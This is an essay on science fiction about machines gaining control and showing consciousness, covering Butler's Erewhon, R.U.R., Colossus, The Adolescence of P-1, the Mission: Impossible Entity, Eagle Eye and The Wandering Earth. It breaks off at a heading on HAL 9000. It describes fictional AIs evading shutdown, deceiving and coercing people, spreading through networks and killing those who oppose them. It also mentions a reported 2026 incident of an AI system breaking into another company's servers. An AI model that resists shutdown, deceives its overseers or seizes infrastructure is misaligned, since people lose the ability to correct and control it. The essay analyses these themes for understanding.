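# Machine Control and Machine Consciousness in Science Fiction

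## Machine minds in fiction: the main ideas and a short history

Machines that take charge of weapons, communications or whole societies are among the oldest subjects of science fiction. The idea goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, predicted in a letter to a newspaper that machines would one day hold supremacy over the earth. Novelists, playwrights and film-makers have returned to it ever since. In many of their stories the machine also acquires some kind of mind, and people often assume that the mind is what makes the machine dangerous.

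The best-known case is Skynet, the military computer network that starts a nuclear war in James Cameron's *Terminator* films. *Cineplexity*, a September 2026 radio discussion among Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, played clips of two lines that describe what happened to Skynet. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says, "They say it got smart, a new order of intelligence." In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot says, "It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern Time, August 29."

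Most viewers probably hear these as two ways of saying the same thing. EBSCO's reference entry *The Terminator (film)* describes Skynet in the 1984 film as developing self-awareness, although the soldier's line mentions only intelligence. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) describes technology in such films advancing until it becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity", as though it became all three at once.

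A smarter Skynet can do things it could not do before, such as foreseeing an enemy's next move. Whether self-awareness also adds abilities depends on what the word means. If the network has only acquired a description of itself, it gains the practical ability to plan for its own shutdown. The gain is much harder to identify if the network has begun to experience something, and philosophers disagree about whether there would be any. Either way, in the 1991 speech, as Kellman and Bahr recount it, people have already removed human decisions from strategic defence by the time the network becomes self-aware.

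### The basic terms

Much of the trouble comes from words that overlap in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to solve problems, over a narrow or a wide range of tasks | A chess program, whose range is very narrow |
| Agency | The capacity to plan, choose and act towards goals | A dog that fetches its lead because it wants to go out |
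| Consciousness | Having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or the machine | A person asleep and dreaming |
| Self-awareness | Representing oneself as a distinct thing with a past and a future | A person lying awake over a remark she made yesterday |
| Sentience | The capacity to feel, above all pleasure and pain | A dog when someone treads on its paw |
| Control | The power to decide what a system does, in a way that people cannot readily overrule | An office thermostat behind a locked cover |

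None of the six implies all the others, as ordinary cases show. The locked thermostat controls when the heating runs, and staff without a key can't change it, yet hardly anyone supposes that it feels the cold. A chess program can beat a world champion but has no power over anything except the pieces. The dreamer has vivid experiences without deciding anything. An hour later, in dreamless sleep, she has no experiences but is still intelligent, since she will wake up able to do her job. The dog has goals and feels pain, but its owner controls where it goes. (How far a dog represents its own past and future is disputed.) Even self-awareness can be so minimal that nobody would expect experience to go with it. An office printer, for example, can report its own model number, the pages it has printed and the week its toner will run out.

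Some mental properties do imply others. Anything that feels pain is having an experience, so sentience always involves consciousness, and an agent that plans presumably needs at least a little intelligence. Intelligence and consciousness are logically separate, but it could turn out that any machine intelligent enough to run a country's power supply would also be conscious, for reasons nobody has yet found. Even so, a writer who makes a machine conscious still has to explain how it gained control.

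*Artificial general intelligence* means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, unlike a chess program, which does one. *Infrastructure* means the shared systems a society runs on, such as communications, power, transport, defence and finance. A *takeover* is the event or process by which a machine gains control that people did not mean to give it or can no longer take back. In an *awakening plot*, a machine seizes control because it has become conscious or self-aware.

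### Butler's two arguments

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*, to machinery. He wrote that machines form a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argued that people play the role natural selection plays for plants and animals by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. In doing so, he wrote, they steadily give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will in time be to machines what intellect has been to the human race.

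In Butler's story, machines gain control without a rebellion. Each year more people spend more of their lives tending machines, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, comfortably fed but no longer in charge. Butler thought this arrangement would be fairly stable because the machines would need people to build and repair them. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine on earth, and added that if his readers found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

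Butler's letter never uses the word "consciousness". He gives his future machines "minds", which he imagines as perpetually calm and free of ambition and regret, but his argument is based on the dependence between humans and machines, not on these minds.

Butler rewrote the piece in 1865 for a London paper under the title "The Mechanical Creation" and then enlarged it again, as he explains in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who reaches a country that has destroyed its machines. The enlarged version became three chapters of the novel, in which the traveller translates the treatise that persuaded the people to destroy them. In this version, the treatise opens with consciousness.

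Its fictional author asks the reader to imagine the earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have been sure, wrongly, that it could never produce anything conscious. By the same reasoning, the fact that machines have little consciousness now gives no security "against the ultimate development of mechanical consciousness", since a mollusc has little consciousness too. The author then supposes that conscious beings have existed for about twenty million years and compares this with how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. If the world lasts another twenty million years, the author suggests, machines could become almost anything.

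He next attacks the distinction between the conscious and the merely mechanical. One kind of plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. "What is consciousness if this is not consciousness?" he asks. He anticipates the objection that the potato is only responding to light and heat, and asks in reply whether every human sensation is not also chemical and mechanical.

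This leads him to a dilemma. Either actions that people call mechanical may contain more consciousness than they allow, so that the higher machines already have the germs of it, or human beings may have descended from things with no consciousness, so that conscious machines might descend from today's unconscious ones. The one obstacle he admits is that machines do not appear to reproduce. He answers it in the next chapter, *The Machines*, by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People may play the same part in the reproduction of machines.

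This argument that conscious machines are possible is hard to fault, but it does much less to show that they are likely. The rapid progress that alarms Butler's author is in power, precision and self-regulation, and he gives no reason to expect experience to grow along with them. In the potato example, he calls the plant's pursuit of light consciousness without arguing for it, though by the definitions above it is at most rudimentary agency.

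Butler discusses machine consciousness at length in *Erewhon*. "Conscious" and its relatives occur 26 times in the first machine chapter alone, and the whole chapter is about whether machines could become conscious. In the last of the three machine chapters, also called *The Machines*, his fictional author compares an engine with its driver. The driver is conscious of his wants and the engine does not seem to be, "but this is temporary". The critic Bob Mondello is therefore wrong to write, in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), that even in *Erewhon* Butler "barely touched on" the notion that machines would develop consciousness, though this would be a fair description of the letter of 1863.

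Mondello's claim has some support. When Butler's author explains how machines come to *rule*, he drops consciousness and returns to the argument of the letter. Machines "serve that they may rule", he writes, and "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." He reckons that if every machine and all knowledge of how to make one vanished overnight, humans would be extinct in six weeks, so people cannot refuse the machines what they need. The last chapter even includes the prediction that no clash of desires will ever be sharp enough to cause a fight. The self-regulation he has in mind is also modest. One of his examples is the governor, a device similar to a thermostat, by which a steam engine regulates its own power. *Erewhon* therefore contains one argument that machines may become conscious and another that they will come to dominate, and Butler does not base the second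 on the first.

It is uncertain how far Butler believed any of this. He attributes the treatise to an invented author, and the traveller who translates it complains more than once that he cannot follow it. Butler also presented the opposing argument, which he had first made in a second newspaper article. An Erewhonian critic replies that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs": a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, a machine has no more interests of its own than a leg does, so people cannot lose control to it. The governor and the engine that oils itself are hard to reconcile with this reply, because a machine that regulates itself is unlike an ordinary limb. In the novel, the Erewhonians are persuaded by the treatise and destroy their machines.

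### From R.U.R. to the 2020s

Butler had few immediate followers, though *The Wreck of the World*, a novel published in 1889 under the name William Grove, already has machines in revolt. The Czech writer Karel Čapek set the pattern with his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, which gave English the word "robot". His robots are made of artificial living matter and look like people. In the English stage version (Capek, 1923), the factory's manager, Domin, explains that a good engineer found human beings needlessly complicated. A man feels happy, plays the piano and goes for walks, none of which helps him to weave or count. The engineer left all that out, so the robots have "an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul". Čapek separates intelligence from sentience here for a commercial reason, since feelings would make the robots more expensive.

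Now and then a robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the managers blame a product defect, while Helena Glory, a campaigner for the robots' welfare who marries Domin, sees a soul emerging. To please her, the factory's chief physiologist secretly alters the formula and makes a few hundred robots more human. These lead a worldwide revolt in which the robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. This is a mistake, because the formula is lost, their bodies will wear out, and Alquist cannot rediscover how to make more robots. At the end of the play, he finds two humanised robots, a young man and a young woman, who will start the race again like Adam and Eve.

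*R.U.R.* looks like the first great awakening plot because a change in the robots' inner life sets off the revolt. That change explains why the robots want to rebel, but not why they win so easily. They win easily because they far outnumber human beings and because people had long used them as soldiers, and both were true before anyone changed the robots' formula.

By the 1950s real computers filled whole rooms, and fictional computers became larger too. Isaac Asimov wrote a series of stories about a giant computer called Multivac. Machine minds also appeared in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), which was released as a film in 1970, and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) introduced the ship's computer HAL 9000. Mondello recalls HAL as a shock, because film robots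 until then had mostly done someone else's bidding and were "about brawn, not brain". This was true of cinema, but science fiction readers had been familiar with thinking machines for years.

From the late 1970s, writers increasingly imagined a machine spread through a network. Arthur C. Clarke had already used the idea in "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a story about the telephone system. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* followed in 1977, the film *WarGames* in 1983 and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* in 1984. *The Terminator* opened in October 1984, and Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) traces the film's debt to HAL. *The Matrix* came in 1999. Films of the 2020s include *The Creator* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), whose villain is an artificial intelligence known only as the Entity.

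According to Mondello, people in the late twentieth century worried about ceding control to technology, while people in the twenty-first worry about losing it. The dates do not fit very well, since Butler described people ceding control in 1863, Čapek described them losing it in 1920, and in the Skynet films they do both. A clearer change is that the stories now seem closer to reality. Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" has become shorthand for 22 July 2026, amid news that an OpenAI system had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

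Skynet is a convenient name for such an event, but it keeps the old ambiguity, since it can mean a machine that became intelligent, one that became conscious, or one that people had already given weapons. How do fictional machines gain control? Does consciousness make them take it? And what can we learn from the answers about the public that has long watched and read these stories?

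## How fictional machines gain control of networks and infrastructure

Many takeover stories do not clearly distinguish between access, authority and control. A machine has *access* to a system, such as a power grid, when it can read the system's data or send it signals. It has *authority* when the system acts on its decisions, even if an engineer can still overrule them. It has *control* only when people can no longer readily overrule those decisions.

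On an airliner, a passenger's phone may have access to the cabin wi-fi but no authority over anything. The autopilot has authority over the wings and engines, but the pilot can take it back by pressing a button. If the button failed, the autopilot would have control of the aircraft, even though the autopilot itself had not changed.

Whether a machine has control therefore depends partly on what people can do. They may be unable to reach the machine or may not know it is there. They may be able to reach it but fear its retaliation. Or they may be able to switch it off safely but depend on it for heating, food and money.

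Fictional machines gain control in four main ways. In the simplest, people deliberately give them authority, as they do with Skynet. A machine can also spread through connected computers and take authority that nobody gave it. A machine with little direct power can threaten or deceive people into acting for it. Finally, people can gradually become unable to do without machines, which is how the machines win in Butler's letter of 1863. Most of the longer plots combine several of these methods.

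A machine can do terrible damage without gaining control. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* counts *Gog* (1954) among the first films with a computer in a central role. In the film, a giant computer runs a secret military base and turns against the staff, but only because foreign saboteurs have altered its program and taken control from the staff.

### Colossus, step by step

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *The Forbin Project*, have nearly the same plot, which sets out the stages of a machine takeover more clearly than any other well-known story of this kind.

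Colossus starts with more power than most fictional machines ever gain. Charles Forbin's team builds it inside the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. It has its own nuclear reactor, and a moat of radiation keeps people out. At the start of the film, Forbin walks out of the machine alone, switches it on and closes a bomb-proof door behind him. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the novel's president telling the world that its defence is now "the responsibility of a machine", and also quotes the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus".

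The designers of Colossus leave out an off switch to protect its value as a nuclear deterrent. If the president could turn it off, a spy or a traitor might do so too, so they treat every means of human intervention as a weakness. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, a review of the novel, calls this reasoning "plausible, but not great". It is sound for an enemy who wants to stop the machine, since a sealed mountain protects against that, but it does nothing for owners who want to stop it themselves. For that case, the designers rely on the assurance that the machine has no fear, hate or envy and cannot act unless there is a threat, but nobody asks who decides what counts as a threat.

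Colossus has authority over the missiles from its first morning because people chose to give it that authority, and they have no way to take it back. Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019) recounts that the president is eager to activate the machine and that Forbin switches it on despite his misgivings.

In its first message, Colossus warns that there is another system. People gave Colossus access to secret intelligence reports so that it could do its job, and it has deduced from them that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, called Guardian. The director of the CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. In the film, Forbin responds that Colossus may be built better than expected, treating the surprise as good news about the product.

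Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. This worries Forbin more in the novel than in the film because a computer he built "shouldn't be able to ask at all", as the publisher Hachette's summary puts it. He still agrees, since talking to the other side's computer seems to fit the task of defending the country. In the film, the president hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. According to Science Fiction Filmsite, Colossus gets the link by threatening people with their own missiles, but this combines two scenes, and the threats come later. People grant the first link freely, and it is the last thing Colossus gets without using force.

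Both governments take precautions to protect their secrets. The machines begin with simple arithmetic, move on to calculus, and soon use a language that no one on either side can read, so nobody can tell what they are sending each other. The two leaders agree to cut the connection.

For a moment this works. The fan reviewer Jovial Jay, in *Colossus*, notes that displays in the control room show Colossus trying one alternative route after another to reach Guardian. It fails. The line belongs to people, and Colossus cannot mend it. It can, however, fire missiles, and so it demands that people mend the line. When they refuse, as Frame Rated's *Colossus* recounts, its screen reads "ACTION WILL BE TAKEN" and later "MISSILE LAUNCHED". Colossus has fired at an oil field in Siberia, and Guardian fires at an air force base in Texas. The leaders restore the connection. Colossus shoots down the missile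 heading for Texas, but the other destroys the oil field and a nearby town. (In the novel the computers stop both missiles, and the explosions still kill thousands.)

Colossus has had authority over the missiles from the beginning, and only the target of its threat changes in this scene. Deterrence depends on making an enemy believe that you will carry out your threat, and the builders had spent years making Colossus as believable as possible. It is also safe inside its mountain, so a nuclear exchange would do it little harm. The human decision that matters is to reconnect the machines, and it is hard to say that the leaders were wrong to do so. Both governments then lie to the public. The Soviets blame a meteorite, and the Americans blame a test that went off course. The lies spare them some embarrassment and leave a few scientists to deal with the machines in secret.

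Once the line is restored, neither country has a defence system of its own, because the computers they built to deter each other now act together against both. Sources differ on the outcome. The essay *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California website, says the American machine destroys the Soviet one. In the film, Colossus announces that the two have joined, and SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* also describes a single entity at the end.

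Forbin and Guardian's designer, Kuprin, meet in Europe to plan a way out. The machines learn of the meeting, order Forbin home, and tell the Soviet government to kill Kuprin or lose Moscow. Soviet agents kill him. Colossus also wants to watch Forbin day and night. It has no cameras or microphones in his rooms, so it orders people to install them. They comply under threat, and Colossus can then use the equipment to detect further resistance.

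Colossus still has to take a human's word about human needs, which lets Forbin deceive it. He tells it that he needs a mistress and that people need privacy for such things. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires. When he says every night, it replies that it asked what he required, not what he wanted, and they settle on four. The supposed mistress is his colleague Cleo Markham, who carries messages between Forbin and the rest of the team.

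One of the conspirators' two plans is to overload Colossus with a modified test program. Colossus notices and orders the execution of the two programmers responsible, and military police shoot them outside the building. Colossus has no soldiers of its own, so it relies on people to obey its orders, as it did when it had Kuprin killed.

The second plan is cleverer. Colossus cannot do the regular servicing that nuclear missiles need, so over three years maintenance crews will install dummies in place of the parts that set off the warheads. Colossus will go on issuing threats it can no longer carry out. It seems to help the plan when it orders both countries to re-aim their missiles at the nations not yet under its control, which gives the crews an excuse to open them all at once. But Colossus has been watching the crews and is waiting to reveal this until it can make an example of them.

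Finally, Colossus orders the world's television and radio stations to connect themselves to its system by a Friday morning deadline, and they comply. Speaking as "the voice of world control", it offers people a choice between peace with plenty and the peace of the dead. It detonates two missiles in their silos, one in each country, to punish the sabotage. In the novel it also destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will come to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest", according to the text of the speech in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. Colossus tells Forbin that in time he will love it, and he replies "Never!", while the last word of the novel is "Never?"

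The speech predicts that Colossus will come to hold power by different means. It has ruled by threats, which require it to keep watching everyone. If it really does feed people and cure them, they'll have their own reasons to keep it running. This has largely happened in the first sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). According to Dellinger, a group called the Sect worships the machine five years later. Forbin and his allies use instructions radioed from Mars to strip it of its memory, then discover that it had been preparing to defend the earth against the Martians. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), people free of Colossus find that they need it, and Forbin's colleague Ted Blake and his group get it working again.

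For most of the film, Colossus can do little except calculate, send messages and launch missiles. People install the cameras, shoot the programmers and connect the transmitters. SF Encyclopedia calls the computer "practically omnipotent", which describes the last scene better than the earlier ones. The essay *Colossus* is more accurate in saying that the plot requires audiences to accept that both superpowers irrevocably gave up control of their missiles. The remaining steps follow quite naturally from that.

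The steps by which Colossus takes control would be the same if it felt nothing. The plot does need it to have agency, because a computer that only answered questions would not have asked for a link. TCM describes Colossus as "assuming a personality of its own" when the leaders cut the line. But Colossus gives an ordinary reason for its actions, which is that people built it to prevent war, and Jovial Jay points to Forbin's warning that the machine takes words literally.

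### Machines that spread

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program takes control of computers by breaking into them. Gregory Burgess, a University of Waterloo student who wants to break into computers, reads an article about a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses by changing its moves after a loss. He writes a program on the same principle. It follows any telephone link to another computer, tries to break in, records what failed, and adjusts the next attempt. When it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself and everything it has learned.

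The university catches him and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers, and this time he designs the program to avoid detection. When it begins to spread, he sends a second program to destroy it. The first program stops responding, and he assumes it has been destroyed.

Burgess's assumption that the program has stopped is the decisive human mistake in the book, and an easy one to make. He had built the program to hide, so he could not tell from its silence whether it was still running. Three years later the program, P-1, contacts him at work. It now occupies about 20,000 large computers, almost every one in the United States, and speaks fluent English. P-1 explains that its instructions to find more memory and avoid detection were enough like hunger and fear to start it thinking. It became self-aware once it had enough storage, after it had already done most of its spreading.

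P-1 has access nearly everywhere, but unlike Colossus, it is safe only while people don't know it exists, because any operator can switch off the machine he is standing next to. P-1 learns that power failures and human beings are its two great dangers, and it looks for somewhere safer. It finds Pi-Delta, a secure government site that can run for long periods without outside supplies, but discovers that it can't take control of the site from outside and needs someone who can physically enter. It also wants an experimental form of memory large enough to hold all of P-1 in one place, so it gives Burgess the money to set up a company to build it.

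P-1, a machine that spread by itself, ends up hiring people. Under pressure from a Navy investigator named Burke, Burgess gets P-1 into Pi-Delta as a security monitor. P-1 judges Burke dangerous and kills him by deceiving a flight controller, who has real authority over the plane. It alters the controller's screen, so the controller gives bad instructions and the plane crashes. When the army attacks the site and destroys the antennas P-1 is trying to escape through, soldiers kill Burgess, and P-1 blows up the building. Months later, Burgess's widow types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo and gets an answer in Pig Latin telling her to cool it.

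The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), spreads through today's much denser networks. It begins as a cyberweapon and escapes its makers. By the time American intelligence chiefs meet to discuss it, it has been inside defence, intelligence and financial networks worldwide. The governments that learn about it mostly want to own it, so they compete for the two halves of a key that gives access to its original source code, which gives the Entity time.

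The Entity, the artificial intelligence in the *Mission: Impossible* films *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*, mainly uses false information. In the opening scene of *Dead Reckoning*, it shows the crew of a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*, an enemy vessel that isn't there. They fire a torpedo, which comes back and sinks them. Later it removes a man from airport surveillance pictures while he is standing in the building. In Venice it imitates the voice of a member of Ethan Hunt's team over the radio and sends Hunt the wrong way. Its human agent, Gabriel, kills for it. In *The Final Reckoning* it also has followers inside governments, and it takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another until only the American one remains.

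The Entity plans to start a nuclear war and survive it in a data vault in South Africa, which gives Hunt a chance to trap it. He recovers its source code from the wreck of the *Sevastopol*. His team combines the code with a program written by his colleague Luther Stickell and lures the Entity into a small drive, which another colleague, Grace, pulls out at exactly the right moment. The American president, whose advisers press her to strike first, takes the country's missiles offline. If a machine can seize an arsenal only through a connection, people can stop it by breaking that connection, though the characters in these films realize this late.

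### Machines that act through people

In *Eagle Eye* (2008), directed by D. J. Caruso, a computer under the Pentagon called ARIIA has almost unlimited access but is blocked by a single lock. It collects intelligence from telephones, cameras and databases. ARIIA advises against a strike on a suspected terrorist because it cannot be sure who he is. The president orders the strike anyway, which kills civilians at a funeral and leads to revenge bombings of Americans. ARIIA concludes that the government has become a danger to the people and decides to kill the president and those who would succeed him, except for the secretary of defence, who had accepted its advice.

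An Air Force officer, Ethan Shaw, has locked the plan so that only he can release it. ARIIA kills him in a traffic accident it has arranged and turns to his identical twin, Jerry, who works in a copy shop. It puts a fortune in Jerry's bank account and bomb materials in his flat, phones to say the FBI is about to arrive, and afterwards offers him the only way out. Rachel Holloman, a single mother, gets a call threatening the train taking her son to Washington with his school band. Both obey, and ARIIA helps them using traffic lights, trains, cranes and advertising screens.

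Other people do smaller jobs for it. One delivers a case, another makes a necklace out of an explosive crystal, and a third puts a trigger into a trumpet. None of them knows enough to object. The boy is to play the national anthem on the trumpet in front of the president while his mother sits in the audience wearing the necklace, and one high note will set off the crystal.

Jerry and Rachel know that they are taking part in something bad and obey out of fear, while the others obey because each task looks harmless. Giving people harmless-looking tasks takes ARIIA much less effort than frightening them, and they are less likely to resist. (In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon*, from 2006, the program goes further and runs a whole organisation of recruits.) Both methods depend on people doing what ARIIA predicts, but Rachel refuses an order to kill Jerry, an FBI agent begins to believe Jerry's story,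 and Jerry gets into the Capitol and fires into the air before the note. At the Pentagon, meanwhile, people are able to walk up to ARIIA and destroy it.

### Machines that people cannot do without

In Frant Gwo's *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a Chinese blockbuster and prequel to his 2019 film, the sun is dying and governments build thousands of giant engines to push the earth out of the solar system. Human staff could not design, build and coordinate the engines in time, so the governments give much of the work to a series of increasingly powerful computers, ending with 550W. The computer prefers to be called MOSS, which is how "550W" reads upside down.

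The characters have good reason to hand over this authority. When the engines on the moon go wrong and the moon begins to fall, the earth can escape only if its engines fire together, which requires people to restart the internet. The computer scientist Tu Hengyu dives into a flooded data centre in Beijing to restart it but drowns, and a digital copy of his mind, running inside 550W, finishes the work. Astronauts stay behind on the moon to manually set off the nuclear weapons that break it apart.

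550W looks like a tool that helped save everyone until a scene during the credits, when the machine, now called MOSS, tells the copy of Tu that it was behind the film's disasters, including the fall of the moon. If this claim is true, the takeover happened without any character noticing. People could have disconnected 550W at any time, but then nothing would have coordinated the engines. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which is set later, MOSS tries to fly a space station carrying human embryos away from an Earth it judges lost, under a plan the world government has approved. The astronaut Liu Peiqiang sets fire to MOSS with a bottle of vodka and steers the station into the flames that save the planet.

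In British and American science fiction, computers that control infrastructure more often refuse an order at a dramatic moment. MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth* (2019), hardly needs to refuse any, because people gave it the aim of preserving civilisation. The dispute in the film is over whether civilisation can survive without the people who are alive now.

### The cases compared

| Story | What the machine controls | Route | What people could still do | How it ends |
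|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966; film 1970) | Nuclear missiles, then governments and broadcasting | Authority handed over, then threats | Cut the line to Guardian; service the missiles; meet in private | The machine rules the world |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Almost every large computer in the United States | Spread, then paid and deceived helpers | Switch off single computers; attack the secure site | The site is destroyed; P-1 survives elsewhere |
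| *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning* (2023, 2025) | Digital information and most nuclear arsenals | Spread and deception, with human followers | Use paper; disconnect missiles; recover the source code | Hunt's team traps the Entity in a drive |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008) | Surveillance, traffic, trains and drones | Threats and deception | Disobey; walk up to the computer and break it | The plot fails and people destroy ARIIA |
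| *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) | Construction and planetary engines | Authority handed over, dependence, deception | Restart networks and set off bombs by hand | The earth survives; MOSS stays in charge of much of it |

People keep some power in every row, and when they win, they nearly always use physical means, such as pulling a plug, using fire or handling a drive. Colossus wins because its builders removed those options in advance.

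### What the plots make easy

Fictional computers can usually communicate with one another at once, while real ones often cannot. In 1971, a year after the film of *Colossus*, the American programmer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on an early network, but only if they were the same make and ran the same operating system. According to Frame Rated, the filmmakers had advice from scientists at the University of California, where the first attempts to link computers had run into trouble because the machines could not interpret each other's data. The film addresses this problem by having Colossus and Guardian build a common language from simple arithmetic, though a shared language would not let one machine run the other's programs.

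Ryan makes P-1's spread between computers fairly plausible. P-1 starts on an IBM System/360. IBM designed the different models in this family to run the same programs, and businesses and universities all over North America had bought them. Ryan's figures for memory are less convincing. The novel gives P-1 a total of 5,800 megabytes, or about 290 kilobytes per computer. The magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that this was too little to hold such a mind. The Entity's takeover of several rival states' nuclear arsenals is less plausible than P-1's spread, because real states built their command systems separately, in secret and on different equipment. The first film is more realistic about the limits of networks when intelligence officials have rooms full of typists copy files onto paper, where the Entity cannot alter them.

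Stories also tend to leave out how the machine gets its electricity, which is convenient for the writer, though Jones gives Colossus a reactor and Ryan makes the fear of power cuts one of P-1's motives. In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), an underground machine left behind by an extinct people called the Krell draws energy from the planet's core and, according to Science Fiction Filmsite, has repaired itself for thousands of years. Because it repairs itself, the film doesn't have to explain who maintains it. Most fictional computers can't repair themselves, yet they never seem to wear out. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is an exception, and its ending depends on the machine wearing out.

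The film of *Colossus* treats maintenance as the machine's one weakness, and the plan to fit dummy parts in its missiles is a good one. It fails because Colossus can tell what the crews are doing, and the film never really explains how. A camera might show a technician opening a missile, but Colossus would have to test the new part to know that it won't work, and the crews report the test results.

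Some fictional machines are easier to switch off than others. The astronaut in *2001* can climb into HAL's memory and disconnect it by hand, and ARIIA is as exposed as any other equipment in a basement. A switch is less useful against a machine that has copied itself, because Burgess could turn off one computer and still not know how many copies were running elsewhere. Guardian falls between these cases. Frame Rated points out that the Soviets spread it over several linked sites, so anyone trying to shut it down would have to reach all of them before it fired.

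Human labour is the hardest thing for a machine to replace, as Čapek's robots discover too late. Skynet should have the same problem after its nuclear war. Colossus avoids it by keeping its workforce alive and frightened. By the end of the film, it has ordered half a million inhabitants to leave Crete so that a larger successor it has designed can be built into the island under Forbin's supervision.

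## How fiction shows that a machine is conscious

Novelists can show that a machine is conscious more easily than film-makers can, because a narrator can simply tell the reader that a computer is lonely. A camera can record only behaviour, whether the subject is a machine or a person, so film-makers have to use outward signs and trust the audience to infer the experience behind them.

Audiences readily infer feelings from a machine's behavior because they do the same with people. Someone who cries when he is sad sees a woman crying, knows that she is made much as he is, and concludes that she is sad too. He can't rely on that similarity with a machine. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch says that when an animal behaves as though it feels something, the best explanation is that it does, but that language models "game our criteria". Scriptwriters do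 the same deliberately when they write a machine that seems to feel.

### Eight common signs

For each sign below, it helps to ask whether a machine with goals but no experiences would have any reason to behave the same way.

| Sign | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A voice and the word "I" | HAL chats with the crew of its spaceship | Self-awareness, but only if the machine also keeps track of its own past and plans |
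| A name | MOSS prefers its own name to "550W" | Self-awareness at most, and only when the machine chooses the name |
| Fear of the off switch | HAL begs an astronaut to stop | Agency; also self-awareness if the machine foresees its own end |
| Emotion | A reporter hears pride in HAL's answers | Experience if the emotion is real, but a program can imitate the display |
| Refusal of an order | A repair robot in *Star Trek* won't enter a tunnel | Agency |
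| Curiosity | HAL asks an astronaut whether he has doubts about the mission | Agency, since any planner gains from information |
| Art | The robot Ava, in *Ex Machina*, draws pictures | Skill and perhaps agency; the picture can't show whether she enjoyed drawing it |
| Love | A dying android tells her father she loves him | Experience if the love is real, but a program can imitate this too |

People treat a voice as stronger evidence of consciousness than it is. A telephone menu can play the message "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that", and callers may even answer politely, but the "I" in the recording refers to nothing. A name is even weaker evidence, because people also name ships and storms. It becomes interesting when the machine chooses it, as Samantha does in *Her* (2013).

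Pronouns mostly follow the machine's outward shape. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions* (Robinson, 2015), Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, says that calling Ava "he" would seem wrong and calling her "it" would seem disrespectful, but that "he" would immediately feel right if someone moved her mind into a male body.

A machine's refusal to do something can be dramatic, but it is weak evidence of consciousness. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Quality of Life" (1992), a small repair robot called an exocomp refuses to enter a tunnel, which explodes moments later. The android Data concludes that exocomps may be alive. *"The Quality of Life," Consciousness, and AI*, an essay on the official *Star Trek* site, goes through a study's markers of consciousness, from learning to emotion, and finds that the exocomps meet every major one, though it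 acknowledges simplifying the markers a good deal. The refusal itself shows only that the robot predicted a danger and avoided it, and nobody considers lifts conscious because some of them will not stop at a floor where there is a fire.

Fear of the off switch has the same weakness as evidence of consciousness. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The fear is stronger evidence when the machine works out what shutdown would mean for itself. In *Short Circuit* (1986), the robot Number 5 accidentally crushes a grasshopper, learns that nobody can put it back together, and realises what his makers' plan to disassemble him would do. This is good evidence that he is self-aware, but to dread being disassembled he would also need conscious experience.

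Emotion and love are the only signs that require experience, if they are real, and they are also among the easiest to fake. Writers get round this by presenting the feeling as a fault. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data builds himself a daughter, Lal. The episode guide *Star Trek* (2012) recounts that Lal malfunctions, that the malfunction turns out to be emotional awareness, and that she dies telling her father she loves him. Because Data did not design the emotion, the audience cannot dismiss it as something he put there for show. Čapek's teeth-gnashing robots are an earlier example. But a machine can behave in ways nobody planned without feeling anything.

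### HAL 9000

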